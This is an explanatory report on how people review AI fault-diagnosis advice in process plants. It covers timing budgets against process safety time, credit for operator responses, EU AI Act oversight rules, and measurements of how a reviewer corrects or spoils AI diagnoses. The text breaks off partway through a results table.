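# Human review of AI decision support in industrial plants: where it helps, where it adds delay, and how to measure the difference

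## How people, alarms and AI advice work together in a plant

AI decision support is software that recommends a diagnosis or an action but leaves the decision to a person. Human review is the stage at which a person checks the recommendation, before it takes effect or shortly afterwards. At refineries, chemical works and offshore gas platforms, the recommendation may be as small as an extra inspection or as large as stopping production. Review can catch the software's errors, but it can also introduce new ones, and it takes time, during which a fault may grow.

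Plants that install AI decision support already have a control system, alarms, trained operators and automatic shutdown equipment, and a human review stage has to fit in among them. A large centrifugal compressor in a gas plant, with one bearing beginning to wear, shows where it fits.

### From a worn bearing to a stopped machine

The compressor raises the gas pressure with a rotor that turns thousands of times a minute on a thin film of oil inside its bearings. As a bearing wears, the shaft moves more than it should, and probes beside it measure the movement. The American Petroleum Institute's standard *Machinery Protection Systems* (2014) covers shaft vibration, the shaft's position along its axis, its speed and the temperature of the bearing metal, among other measurements.

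The basic process control system also reads sensors, but it uses the readings to adjust valves and speeds so that pressure, flow and temperature stay where the operators want them. The definition from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users whose alarm guide many regulators recognise, adds that this system performs no safety function with a rated level of reliability. On the compressor, it may hold the gas pressure steady for weeks while the bearing gets worse, because adjusting valves does not repair the bearing. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines an abnormal situation as a disturbance that the basic control system cannot cope with.

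When the vibration reaches a set level, an alarm sounds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former inspector of the British safety regulator, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response by a person. If nobody can say what the response should be, the signal should not be an alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the regulator itself (HSE), divides an alarm function into four parts: a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, the operator's response, and an output element such as a valve that the operator closes. Because the operator's response is part of the function, the function fails if the operator does not respond correctly.

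HSE treats alarms about equipment reliability as general alarms, so an early warning about a worn bearing will normally be a general alarm. It puts alarms that reduce the risk of a major accident in a separate category, which needs more training, testing and documentation. If a plant relies on an alarm to cut such a risk by a factor of more than ten, the alarm and its operator together count as a safety instrumented system.

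The operator in the control room now has to find out what the alarm means. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, divide the response to a hazardous incident into detecting it, diagnosing it and recovering to a safe state. The alarm helps with detection. To diagnose the problem, the operator may send a field technician to listen to the machine, feel its casing and check its oil, or may call in an off-site vibration specialist. Brabazon and Conlin therefore ask whether the people who help with diagnosis can arrive in time and whether the link between control room and field is reliable.

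Diagnosis can be much harder than detection. Sharma and Ganesh, in *Case Study on resolving high vibration issue of a centrifugal compressor*, describe a gas injection compressor on an offshore platform in the Middle East. Vibration at one bearing began to rise after 26 July 2015 and had reached the alarm limit of 51 micrometres by October. The specialists suspected the spacing between the coupled shafts because of how the shaft moved as speed and load rose. An inspection found that the coupling between two compressor stages was stretched by 1.72 mm instead of the recommended 1.32 mm, which had put extra load on the bearing. The repair included a 0.4 mm shim and a realignment as well as a new bearing, which alone would have left the cause in place.

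If nobody acts, automatic equipment takes over. A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that automatically brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. It has sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with the limit, and final elements such as shut-off valves. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) illustrates the order of the layers with a pressure vessel. The control system's target pressure is 3 bar. An alarm sounds at 3.5 bar, the safety instrumented system closes a valve at 3.75 bar, and a relief valve opens at 4 bar, all below the vessel's maximum working pressure of 5 bar. Further layers, such as gas detection and emergency response, limit harm once gas has escaped.

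Rotating machines usually have two vibration limits: an alarm level and a higher trip level, at which the machine shuts down. The engineering blog Vibrationdata bases the alarm level on how the machine ran when it was new and the trip level on what the machine can survive. In its example, a machine that vibrated at 1.8 mm per second at commissioning gets an alarm near 2.9 mm per second and a trip between 7.1 and 8.9. Most decisions for which a plant might want AI advice, and a person to check it, arise when vibration is between those two levels.

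Not every trip belongs to a safety instrumented system. In *Safety system separation*, Popplewell, Kamphaus and colleagues (2016) estimate that perhaps only 10% of the vibration, position and temperature systems on such machines serve a safety function. The rest protect the machine and the business. The safety function usually guards against a bearing failure that lets the shaft move far enough to destroy the seal, which can release toxic or flammable gas. The compressor in this example handles flammable gas, so its owner has made the vibration trip part of the safety instrumented system.

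The layers protect the plant to the extent that they fail independently. In Goteti's vessel example, the controller fails once in ten years, and the automatic trip and the relief valve each fail on one demand in a hundred. The expected rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 explosions a year, or one in 100,000 years. This calculation leaves out the alarm, which is part of the same controller whose failure starts the accident. AI advice can have the same problem. A diagnostic model that reads the same vibration probe as the alarm will be wrong whenever the probe is wrong, and so will a reviewer who looks only at that reading.

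### Where AI enters

Engineers have used statistical models in plants for many years. The AI now available does several jobs, and the table shows how each applies to the bearing.

| Kind of support | Question it addresses | Possible output for the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Is the machine behaving differently from usual? | Vibration is higher than it was at the same speed and load last month |
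| Fault diagnosis | Which fault best explains the readings? | Bearing wear is more likely than misalignment |
| Alarm advice | Which alarm matters most, and what caused it? | The oil temperature alarm follows from the bearing problem |
| Recommended action | What should the operator do? | Reduce the load and prepare to stop |

An anomaly detector can correctly flag a problem that is then misdiagnosed, as the offshore case suggests, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to bad advice about when to stop. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether they are checking the detection, the diagnosis or the advice. Alarm advice matters most in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

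*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts these uses by their place in the plant's computer network. Sensors at the bottom supply data. Some local controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or keep the equipment in a known safe state. One level up, models check the data from a single process for early signs of trouble and alert the operator. Models for the whole site use stored operating data to predict maintenance needs and advise on decisions. Many of the lower-level models run on edge hardware, meaning computers at or near the machine with limited memory, power and speed. Before the AI is used in the plant, developers often rely on simulation-based validation, testing it on a computer model of the process, sometimes together with its human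 users.

Since about 2023, developers have also placed large language models on top of the specialist tools. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which the language model interprets an instruction and its context, produces a plan or recommendation, and calls other software such as databases and simulation models. Many systems also search the plant's own documents to keep the answers factual. For the compressor, such a system might receive the alarm, run the diagnostic model, retrieve the record of the last coupling repair and write the operator a paragraph recommending an inspection. Henkel and colleagues report that these systems have so far mostly assisted people and rarely set their own goals.

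A diagnostic model may produce a fault label and a probability, which a specialist can compare with the vibration data. When a language model explains the output of such tools, the reviewer also has to check the explanation, because it may contain a mistake that none of the tools made. CISA and its partners warn that language models can fabricate plausible but false information, and advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They place language models mainly on the business network, away from the controls. The models' advice can still influence an operator's decision, and safety then depends partly on the person who reads it.

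### Approving, supervising and auditing

Plants can involve a person in at least three ways, and each has a different consequence when that person does nothing.

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action, which is what "human in the loop" usually means. For example, if the AI recommends stopping a compressor, the compressor keeps running until the operator confirms, even if the operator is busy elsewhere.

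Under supervision, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can block, change or reverse what it does. Strictly, this is no longer decision support. If the software starts to shut down a compressor and the operator is too busy to intervene, the compressor stops. CISA urges caution because problems in a system that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends building in points where a person must step in, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a different reading.

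In a later audit, a person reviews a record of recommendations and outcomes, perhaps once a week. This is too late to save this bearing, but it can show that the model confuses coupling faults with bearing wear, so that engineers can correct the model before the next case. The auditor needs a timestamped log of the AI's inputs and outputs. The log also has to record what the operator did, so that the auditor can separate the software's mistakes from the operator's.

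A plant may well combine these, requiring approval for stops and an audit for routine maintenance advice. Review depth, the amount of work a reviewer does before approving, ranges from a glance at the screen to a full independent diagnosis.

### Four activities of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework, developed from a 2025 research seminar, for what a person in any of these roles does. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and it measures effectiveness by the fall in the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes the work as a loop of four activities. Its worked cases are in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but the loop also applies to the compressor with little adjustment.

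Monitoring means observing what the AI produces and comparing it with some standard. For example, the operator sees the recommendation to stop and checks the vibration trend behind it. For this to work, the relevant information has to be available, and the operator has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the trend is three screens away, the operator may not notice it even though it is available.

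Assessing risk means judging what would happen if the AI were wrong. The operator weighs a lost day of production against a wrecked compressor and a possible gas release.

Deciding means choosing whether and how to intervene. The person deciding can accept the recommendation, reject it, reduce the load while a technician takes another reading, or pass the question to someone with more knowledge.

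Intervening means carrying out the decision. The operator needs the authority and skill to do so, and the action has to be feasible at that moment. An operator who must phone a manager before stopping the machine has less control than the procedure may suggest. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. After intervening, the operator has to check whether the vibration falls, which starts the loop again.

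Human oversight can also take place over a longer period. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, developers look for patterns over many cases and may retrain the model, while compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Approval and supervision happen in real time, and audits mostly serve the other two kinds. One person can hold more than one role. A control room operator who uses the AI's advice about the compressor is usually also the person who must notice when the advice is bad, so they have to monitor both the machine and the software, often during the same alarm.

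All four activities take time, and the physical process limits how much is available, because the bearing keeps wearing while the operator thinks. For hazards, engineers call this limit the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if no person or system intervened.

### The two errors in a decision to stop

A decision to stop the compressor or let it run can go wrong in two ways. An unnecessary stop shuts down equipment that has no fault requiring a shutdown, and a missed fault continues until the equipment fails. Popplewell and colleagues discuss a similar pair of errors in automatic protection, spurious trips and missed trips. Spurious trips lead to lost production, and missed trips can destroy the machine or injure people. They note that the main international standards for safety systems do not address spurious trips, so an owner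 who cares about lost production has to set a separate requirement for them.

The obvious way to reduce either missed faults or unnecessary stops is to accept more of the other. For example, lowering the vibration level at which the AI recommends a stop will catch more worn bearings but also stop more healthy machines. Human review can have the same effect, depending on which recommendations reach the reviewer. If a person must approve every stop but never sees the cases in which the AI recommends carrying on, the reviewer can cancel stops but cannot add any. This prevents unnecessary stops when the AI is wrong, but it adds missed faults when the reviewer cancels a correct recommendation, and it cannot catch faults that the AI overlooked. If the reviewer instead sees only the advice to keep running, they can catch some of those faults but will also add some unnecessary stops.

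Both errors can decrease at the same time if the reviewer contributes something the software lacked, such as a second measurement, knowledge of last month's coupling repair, or a better reading of the same data. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, including separate vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. A field technician with a handheld instrument can therefore improve the diagnosis more than a second person looking at the same screen.

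Waiting for the technician's reading may help an operator avoid an unnecessary stop, but it cannot make a worn bearing safer to run. If the operator agrees with the AI but confirms the stop after the bearing has failed, the result is still a missed fault, even though the recommendation and the operator's judgement were both correct.

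## Which decisions can wait for a person, and which must have one

A person can check an AI recommendation only if the equipment stays safe in the meantime, which may be a few seconds or several weeks depending on the decision. Engineering standards and the law add other conditions. Some require people to have control over the AI, while others limit how much safety a plant may claim from a person's response.

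### How many minutes an operator has

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, measures process safety time from the failure to the hazardous event. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a simple division:

*process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change*

This formula starts timing at the alarm, later than the standard does. The later start is more useful for planning a human review, because an operator cannot respond to a failure until something reveals it.

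Suppose the cooling water to the compressor's oil cooler fails one night. The oil, which normally reaches the bearings at 50 °C, starts to warm by half a degree a minute. An alarm sounds at 65 °C. At 95 °C the oil is too thin to hold the shaft off the bearing, and the resulting damage could release gas. By the standard's definition, the process safety time is 90 minutes, but the alarm sounds 30 minutes in, which leaves 60 minutes to respond.

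The operator should not plan to use all 60 minutes. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, recommend that the whole response take no more than half the process safety time. For the compressor, that is 30 minutes, when the oil is at 80 °C. If the operator is late, the automatic trip can still stop the machine ten minutes later, at 85 °C. The 30 minutes must also cover the time the equipment needs.

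| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The sensor and alarm react | 2 |
| The operator notices the alarm | 1 |
| The operator diagnoses the cause and decides | 10 |
| A technician switches to the standby cooler | 5 |
| Cooler oil reaches the bearings and takes effect | 8 |
| Total | 26 |

The equipment and the process take 10 of the 30 minutes, which leaves 20 for people. They need 16, so 4 are spare. Suppose the AI attributes the hot oil to the worn bearing and recommends a lower load. The operator can check the cooling water flow on the screen in a minute or two and see that the AI is wrong. A call to the off-site vibration specialist takes 15 minutes, which is longer than the spare time.

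An earlier alarm would allow time for the call, but it would probably go off on many warm days when nothing was wrong. The response takes 41 minutes with the call, so the process safety time would have to be at least 82 minutes. With the temperature rising half a degree a minute, the alarm would have to sound at 54 °C, only four degrees above normal.

The ten minutes for diagnosis come from Bridges and colleagues, who base them partly on 1983 reliability data for nuclear control rooms. In those data, operators had a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with at least 10 minutes and a 99% chance with 40. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for a simple process with an obvious cause, but they give no figure for faults that are new to the operators and do not count the response to such faults as a layer of protection. AI diagnosis may be most welcome for these faults, but a plant cannot assume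 that an operator will check the advice correctly in a fixed number of minutes.

The rate of change is also rarely constant, so Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates in a simulation of the process. One of their cases is a fuel gas compressor with a normal discharge temperature of 62 °C, an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. When they closed the valve that supplies refrigerant to an upstream condenser, the temperature rose from the alarm to the design limit in well under the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as a minimum for an operator's safety response. High pressure and low liquid level in a distillation column also left too little time. None of the three alarms could count as a safety layer, so the protection had to be automatic.

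Other sources accept shorter times. Bridges and colleagues call for more than 10 minutes if someone has to go into the plant and more than 5 if the operator can do everything from the control room. Rajeshkumar (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, gives 10 to 15 minutes as the usual requirement and says that a process safety time of 10 seconds makes automation mandatory. An alarm that leaves the operator 12 minutes would therefore meet some of these requirements but not EEMUA's. Where the sources disagree, a plant should time its own operators before relying on them to respond.

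### From seconds to weeks

The same calculation sorts the compressor's other decisions.

| Time available | Decision | What a person can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Trip on extreme vibration or loss of oil pressure | Set the limits beforehand and examine the trip afterwards |
| Minutes | Respond to rising oil temperature | Check the AI's advice against one or two other readings, then act |
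| Hours | Diagnose vibration between the alarm and trip levels | Send a technician with a handheld instrument or call the specialist |
| Days or weeks | Choose a date for a bearing or coupling repair | Make a full independent diagnosis and consult the production plan |

A fault can move from one row to another. On the offshore compressor that Sharma and Ganesh studied, vibration took more than two months to climb to the alarm limit, which left specialists plenty of time. But a damaged bearing may get worse much faster in its last hours. A plant that allows four hours for a diagnosis should keep recalculating the remaining time and end the review early if the vibration starts to climb faster. It also needs to decide in advance what happens if nobody has answered by the time the review ends.

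The type of AI is a poor guide to how long a decision can wait. An anomaly detector that monitors oil pressure may have to trigger a response within seconds, while an alert from the same software about a slowly fouling heat exchanger can wait for the next monthly meeting.

### How much safety a plant can credit to an operator

In a calculation like the one for Goteti's pressure vessel, engineers count a protection only if it is an independent protection layer. Such a layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself, and no single failure can disable both it and another layer.

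An operator's response can be such a layer. Rajeshkumar lists four conditions:

- The person who responds must not be the person who caused the problem.
- The response must fit within the process safety time.
- The alarm must be clear, with written steps and trained operators.
- The plant must have evidence that operators can do it reliably.

Bridges and colleagues explain that the rule about the person who caused the problem exists because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instruction that may have led to the first mistake will probably still be there when the alarm sounds. AI can link two mistakes in a similar way. If an operator raises the compressor's load on the AI's bad advice and then asks the same AI why an alarm has sounded, its answer may repeat the error.

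Safety analysts usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm cuts risk tenfold, which means it fails no more than once in ten alarms. In Rajeshkumar's example, an operator closes the wrong valve once in ten years, and the company will tolerate the resulting accident once in a thousand years, so the protections must cut the risk by a factor of 100. The response to the low-level alarm provides a factor of ten, and an automatic trip provides the other ten. If the person who closed the valve is also the only one who can answer the alarm, the response doesn't count, and the trip must provide the whole factor of 100.

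The limit of ten reflects how often people make mistakes. Bridges and colleagues put the best achievable error rate at about 1 in 100 steps for most written procedures, but at 1 in 10 "or a little better" for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm. A plant needs excellent procedures, training, displays and working hours to come close to these rates. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, describes a tool from the chemical company Dow that tests whether an operator deserves one tenfold credit. Assessing a second credit was outside its scope.

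If the control room operator both answers the oil alarm and reviews the AI's diagnosis, the plant can credit only one human layer of protection, because a tired operator can get both wrong. The review may still help, since a better diagnosis makes the response more likely to succeed.

In Britain, HSE divides safety alarms into two classes at the same risk reduction factor of ten, and above it IEC 61511 applies to the whole function. According to EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, the sensor, alarm, operator and final equipment together must then fail on fewer than one demand in ten and meet at least the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61511. A plant that relies on an operator to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten therefore has to prove the reliability of every part, including the operator.

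A separate standard, IEC 62682, covers the management of alarms over their whole life and applies well beyond safety alarms. Kemble notes in a paper on alarms from safety systems that the standard requires that the operator be able to complete the defined response in time, and that it encourages plants to reduce the total number of alarms. An AI message with no defined response, such as "possible bearing wear", therefore belongs on a maintenance list, not in the alarm system.

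### Proving it with a stopwatch

Bridges and colleagues accept expert judgement alone as the basis for a tenfold credit for an operator's response only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, explicit instructions and feedback that the action is working, and does not depend on other people. The response to the compressor's oil alarm fails the last condition because a technician has to switch the coolers, so the plant needs either a calculation or a drill to justify the credit.

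The calculation starts from an error rate of 0.0008, for a task that operators practise several times a day, and multiplies it for each weakness. Slight fatigue doubles it, and a coordinated task without standard rules for spoken communication triples it. Bridges and colleagues regard both as normal in the process industry. For a task that operators practise only *n* times a year, the method also multiplies by roughly (250/*n*)^0.6. If everything else is good, the result for one practice a year is

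0.0008 × 2 × 3 × 27.5 ≈ 0.13

which is too high for the credit. With two practices a year the last factor falls to 18.1 and the result to 0.087, which passes. If the operators are also under high stress, the rate doubles to 0.17 and the response fails again.

The method is useful for finding weak points, but I would not rely on its estimates to two decimal places. The authors' consultancy adapted it from a US nuclear method and added its own internal data. HSE leaves such estimates out of its guidance on operator alarms, saying they need experts to apply them and are subject to user error.

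Drills measure response time directly. At plants of three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, a supervisor or engineer gave a randomly chosen operator a card that described an alarm and the time allowed. The operator carried out the response while someone timed it. The companies tested 12 alarms in 98 drills, on different shifts and mostly with little warning. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed. Operators took an average of 6.3 minutes to respond to a high oil temperature on one compressor, with 30 allowed. The invented compressor's budget of 15 minutes for diagnosis and action looks cautious by comparison.

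These results are less conclusive than they look. The compressor alarm passed all of its drills, but there were only five, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. A plant would need 29 passes without a failure to show a rate below 10%. If all 98 drills count as one sample, the upper limit falls to about 3%, but this assumes that different operators, alarms and sites are interchangeable. The three sites believe that similar responses can be grouped this way.

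The card also removed part of the task. Bridges and colleagues state that the drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm. For real emergencies, they suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for stress, but this has no effect when the observed rate is zero. A plant can instead double the upper limit on the error rate, which gives about 6% for the pooled drills and 90% for the single compressor alarm.

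Testing every operator on every alarm takes a lot of time. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) gives the example of an area with 20 operators and 130 alarms that depend on them. Drilling each operator on each alarm once a year would take 2,600 drills. At 15 minutes each, that is 650 hours, or 32.5 per operator. One US nuclear plant spends 60 hours a year per operator on demonstrations of this kind. The three companies suggest that a sample of 5 to 10% may be enough for similar tasks, which would cut the 2,600 drills to between 130 and 260.

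A drill for reviewing AI advice should start with the alarm on the operator's own screen and include the AI's recommendation. Some of the recommendations should be wrong. If they are all correct, the plant measures only how quickly people agree with the software, which will usually take less time than finding its mistakes.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

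- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state.

The oversight measures must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the context where it is used. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

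Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification systems. An industrial system could therefore act first and let an operator intervene, if the operator has a realistic chance to do so. The article also requires a way to stop the system safely. In a plant, switching off the AI and stopping a compressor are different actions, so the compressor's automatic trip must still work after someone has switched off the AI.

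Industrial AI can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. First, Annex III lists safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This could include a compressor that feeds a public gas network, but a dangerous process alone does not bring a solvent factory under Annex III. Second, AI can be high-risk through product law if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent conformity assessment.

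The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which matters for both routes. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say that a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. They exclude AI that serves solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. Whether a system qualifies depends on the purpose its provider intends.

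For the compressor, this probably excludes a model sold only to schedule maintenance, but may well include one sold to warn of bearing failures that could release gas, even if both use the same sensors and algorithm. A plant cannot safely rely on the seller's stated purpose, though, because under Article 25 a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The boundary is also still unsettled. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that the European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft when the Omnibus was published in July 2026.

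The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties, including human oversight. For the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL correctly lists machinery with the other products due in August 2028, but its list does not show that the applicable law has changed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a memorandum from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, explains that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For most purposes, the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Machinery Regulation therefore becomes the main framework for AI that performs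 a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must use secondary legislation to add the missing health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the European Union's recitals, the laws in Section B will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Article 14 covers human oversight, so that duty should extend to AI safety components in compressors, but the exact wording needed to design a review stage is not yet available.

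The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also be correctable at all times so that it remains safe. If a compressor's AI could count as both a machinery component and a safety component of the gas supply, its owner would be wise to plan for the earlier date, December 2027.

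The joint guidance on AI in operational technology from the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate sets no such deadlines, because it is advice, not law. It recommends bringing in a person when a value crosses a safety threshold, but this works only if the person has enough time to act. On the compressor, it works at 65 °C, where people have 20 minutes. At the 85 °C trip level, it would give the operator a decision that the automatic system should already have made.

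### Should a person approve every shutdown?

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose that human control should increase with risk. They rate an AI system's risk by how much it influences a decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. At the highest risk, a person keeps primary authority and the AI only advises. At medium risk, a person approves the output before anyone acts on it. At low risk, the AI works by itself under supervision.

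The paper applies this to factories in a single sentence. Predictive maintenance may run under supervision, but shutting down production requires a person's approval or full human authority because of its operational consequences. It offers no evidence from a plant, and its three worked examples cover bank loans, student performance and clinic appointments.

The proposal makes sense for a stop whose main purpose is to save money. For example, the AI might recommend stopping the compressor tonight because a bearing may fail next week. A person should approve that decision because an unnecessary stop would lose production, the specialist may have information that the model lacks, and the machine can safely run for another few hours.

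A rating system that requires the most human control where the consequences are most severe fails for a stop that protects people from an immediate hazard. If a compressor loses oil pressure, its bearings may last only seconds, so an operator who needs 11 minutes to notice and diagnose a problem cannot approve the trip in time. Kandikatla and Radeljić make the same mistake with self-driving cars, where they want a person to confirm or control collision avoidance.

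They acknowledge that review can cause delay and may hinder urgent decisions, and they propose keeping oversight proportionate to the risk. But equally risky situations can differ in urgency. A slow leak and a sudden loss of oil pressure can lead to equally serious accidents while leaving very different amounts of time to act. The framework needs a check on the time available before it assigns anyone to approve the action.

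Some stops fall between these cases because they concern safety but leave several minutes to act, such as the one for hot oil. The plant can ask the operator to approve an early stop for hot oil, provided that the automatic trip at 85 °C works whether or not the operator has answered. The operator must also be able to stop the compressor even if the AI does not recommend it. Rajeshkumar points out that when a manual shutdown is part of a safety function, the pushbutton and everything else needed for the action are also part of that function under IEC 61511.

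People can keep authority over the fastest stops by making decisions before and after them. Engineers choose the trip limits and test the equipment before a compressor starts, and a person decides whether it may restart after a trip.

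## Fault diagnosis: testing whether a reviewer corrects the AI

When vibration on the compressor is between the alarm and trip levels, the plant usually has hours to find the cause, so a person has time to check the AI's diagnosis. The check is worth having only if the reviewed diagnosis is right more often than either the AI or the person working alone. Otherwise, the plant would do at least as well using whichever of the two is more accurate alone.

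Trials often make just one of these comparisons. For example, a supplier may show that technicians find more faults with its software than without it. The software then helps the technicians, but their final answers may still be worse than the software's own.

### Correction and spoiling

The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong diagnoses that the reviewer puts right, and the spoiling rate is the share of its right diagnoses that the reviewer makes wrong. Together with the AI's own accuracy, they give the effect of the review:

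*net gain = (AI error rate × correction rate) − (AI accuracy × spoiling rate)*

A correction counts only if the reviewer identifies the right fault. If the AI attributes the problem to the bearing, the technician attributes it to the oil, and the cause is a stretched coupling, the technician has rejected a wrong answer without correcting it.

Suppose the compressor's reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and changes 5% of its correct ones to wrong ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 diagnoses, first with an AI that is 83% accurate and then with an improved version that is 95% accurate.

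| | AI 83% accurate | AI 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses from the AI | 340 | 100 |
| The reviewer puts right | 136 | 40 |
| Right diagnoses from the AI | 1,660 | 1,900 |
| The reviewer makes wrong | 83 | 95 |
| Net change in right diagnoses | +53 | −55 |
| Net gain | +2.65 points | −2.75 points |

The same reviewer raises accuracy with the weaker AI but lowers it with the better one, because the better AI makes fewer errors to correct and gives more right answers that the reviewer could change to wrong ones. Review lowers accuracy when the AI's own accuracy is above the correction rate divided by the sum of the correction rate and the rate at which the reviewer changes right answers to wrong ones, here 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. With the 95% accurate AI, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors improves accuracy only if they change fewer than 2.1% of its right answers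 to wrong ones.

The two rates will probably change when the AI does. The remaining errors may be harder to see, and reviewers who have seen the AI be right for months may stop contradicting it, which would lower both rates. A plant therefore has to measure both rates again after each major update.

The plant can also send the reviewer only the cases the AI is least certain about. If the 95% accurate AI is right in 80% of its 400 least certain diagnoses, the same reviewer would correct 32 wrong diagnoses and change 16 right ones to wrong ones. This depends on the AI being less certain when it is wrong, which the plant has to check.

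The formula compares the reviewed diagnosis only with the AI's, so the plant also needs to know how accurate the reviewer is without the AI. With the 83% accurate AI, the reviewed diagnosis is right in 85.65% of cases. If the vibration specialist is right in 88% of cases without the AI, its advice has lowered the specialist's accuracy by 2.35 percentage points.

### How much a second source can add

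Two sources are complementary if each is right in some cases that the other gets wrong. Researchers usually measure this with a selector oracle, an imaginary judge who picks the right answer whenever either source has it.

Suppose the AI is right in 83% of cases and the specialist in 80%. If the specialist is also wrong in every case that the AI gets wrong, the oracle scores 83%, and choosing between the two answers cannot improve on the AI. If the specialist is right in half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, the oracle scores 91.5%. The specialist is 80% accurate in both examples, so accuracy alone does not show whether someone will be a useful reviewer.

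The oracle can only choose between two existing answers, so a real reviewer can occasionally outperform it by taking a new reading and finding a third.

### A language model as the reviewer

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, preprint, October 2026) measures how much of this potential a reviewer uses when diagnosing industrial faults. The reviewer is a large language model that receives sensor evidence and a diagnosis from another source, then gives the final answer. Many new industrial systems put a language model on top of older diagnostic tools, so the same loss could occur inside a plant's AI before any person sees the result.

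Kim used five datasets. Three contain vibration recordings of bearings, from Case Western Reserve University, Paderborn and the XJTU-SY collection. The fourth comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, and the fifth from a Lam 9600, a commercial machine that etches metal in chip manufacturing. The seven models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, plus Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

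Each model first diagnosed a case from the evidence alone. It then received exactly the same prompt again, and finally the same evidence with one added sentence giving an outside diagnosis. The repeat is necessary because a language model may change its answer when nothing else has changed. Kim subtracted this instability from the effect of wrong advice:

*effect of advice = share of first answers that were right and became wrong after advice − share that became wrong on the repeat*

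Both shares count only cases in which the model's first answer was right.

The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulation, 25 each of normal operation and five faults, and Kim fixed the procedure beforehand. The language models alone were right in 64.67% of cases on average. When they also received the diagnosis from a logistic regression classifier, a fairly simple statistical model trained on 300 other runs, they reached 77.43%, a gain of 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.9). The classifier alone reached 83.33%, 5.9 points more than the language models with its diagnosis (0.7 to 12.0). An oracle that always chose the correct diagnosis when either the language model or the classifier had it would have reached 92.76%.

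Seven models and 150 runs give 1,050 final answers, which Kim's counts divide as follows.

| Classifier alone | Language model alone | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Wrong | Right | 99 | 84 | 15 |
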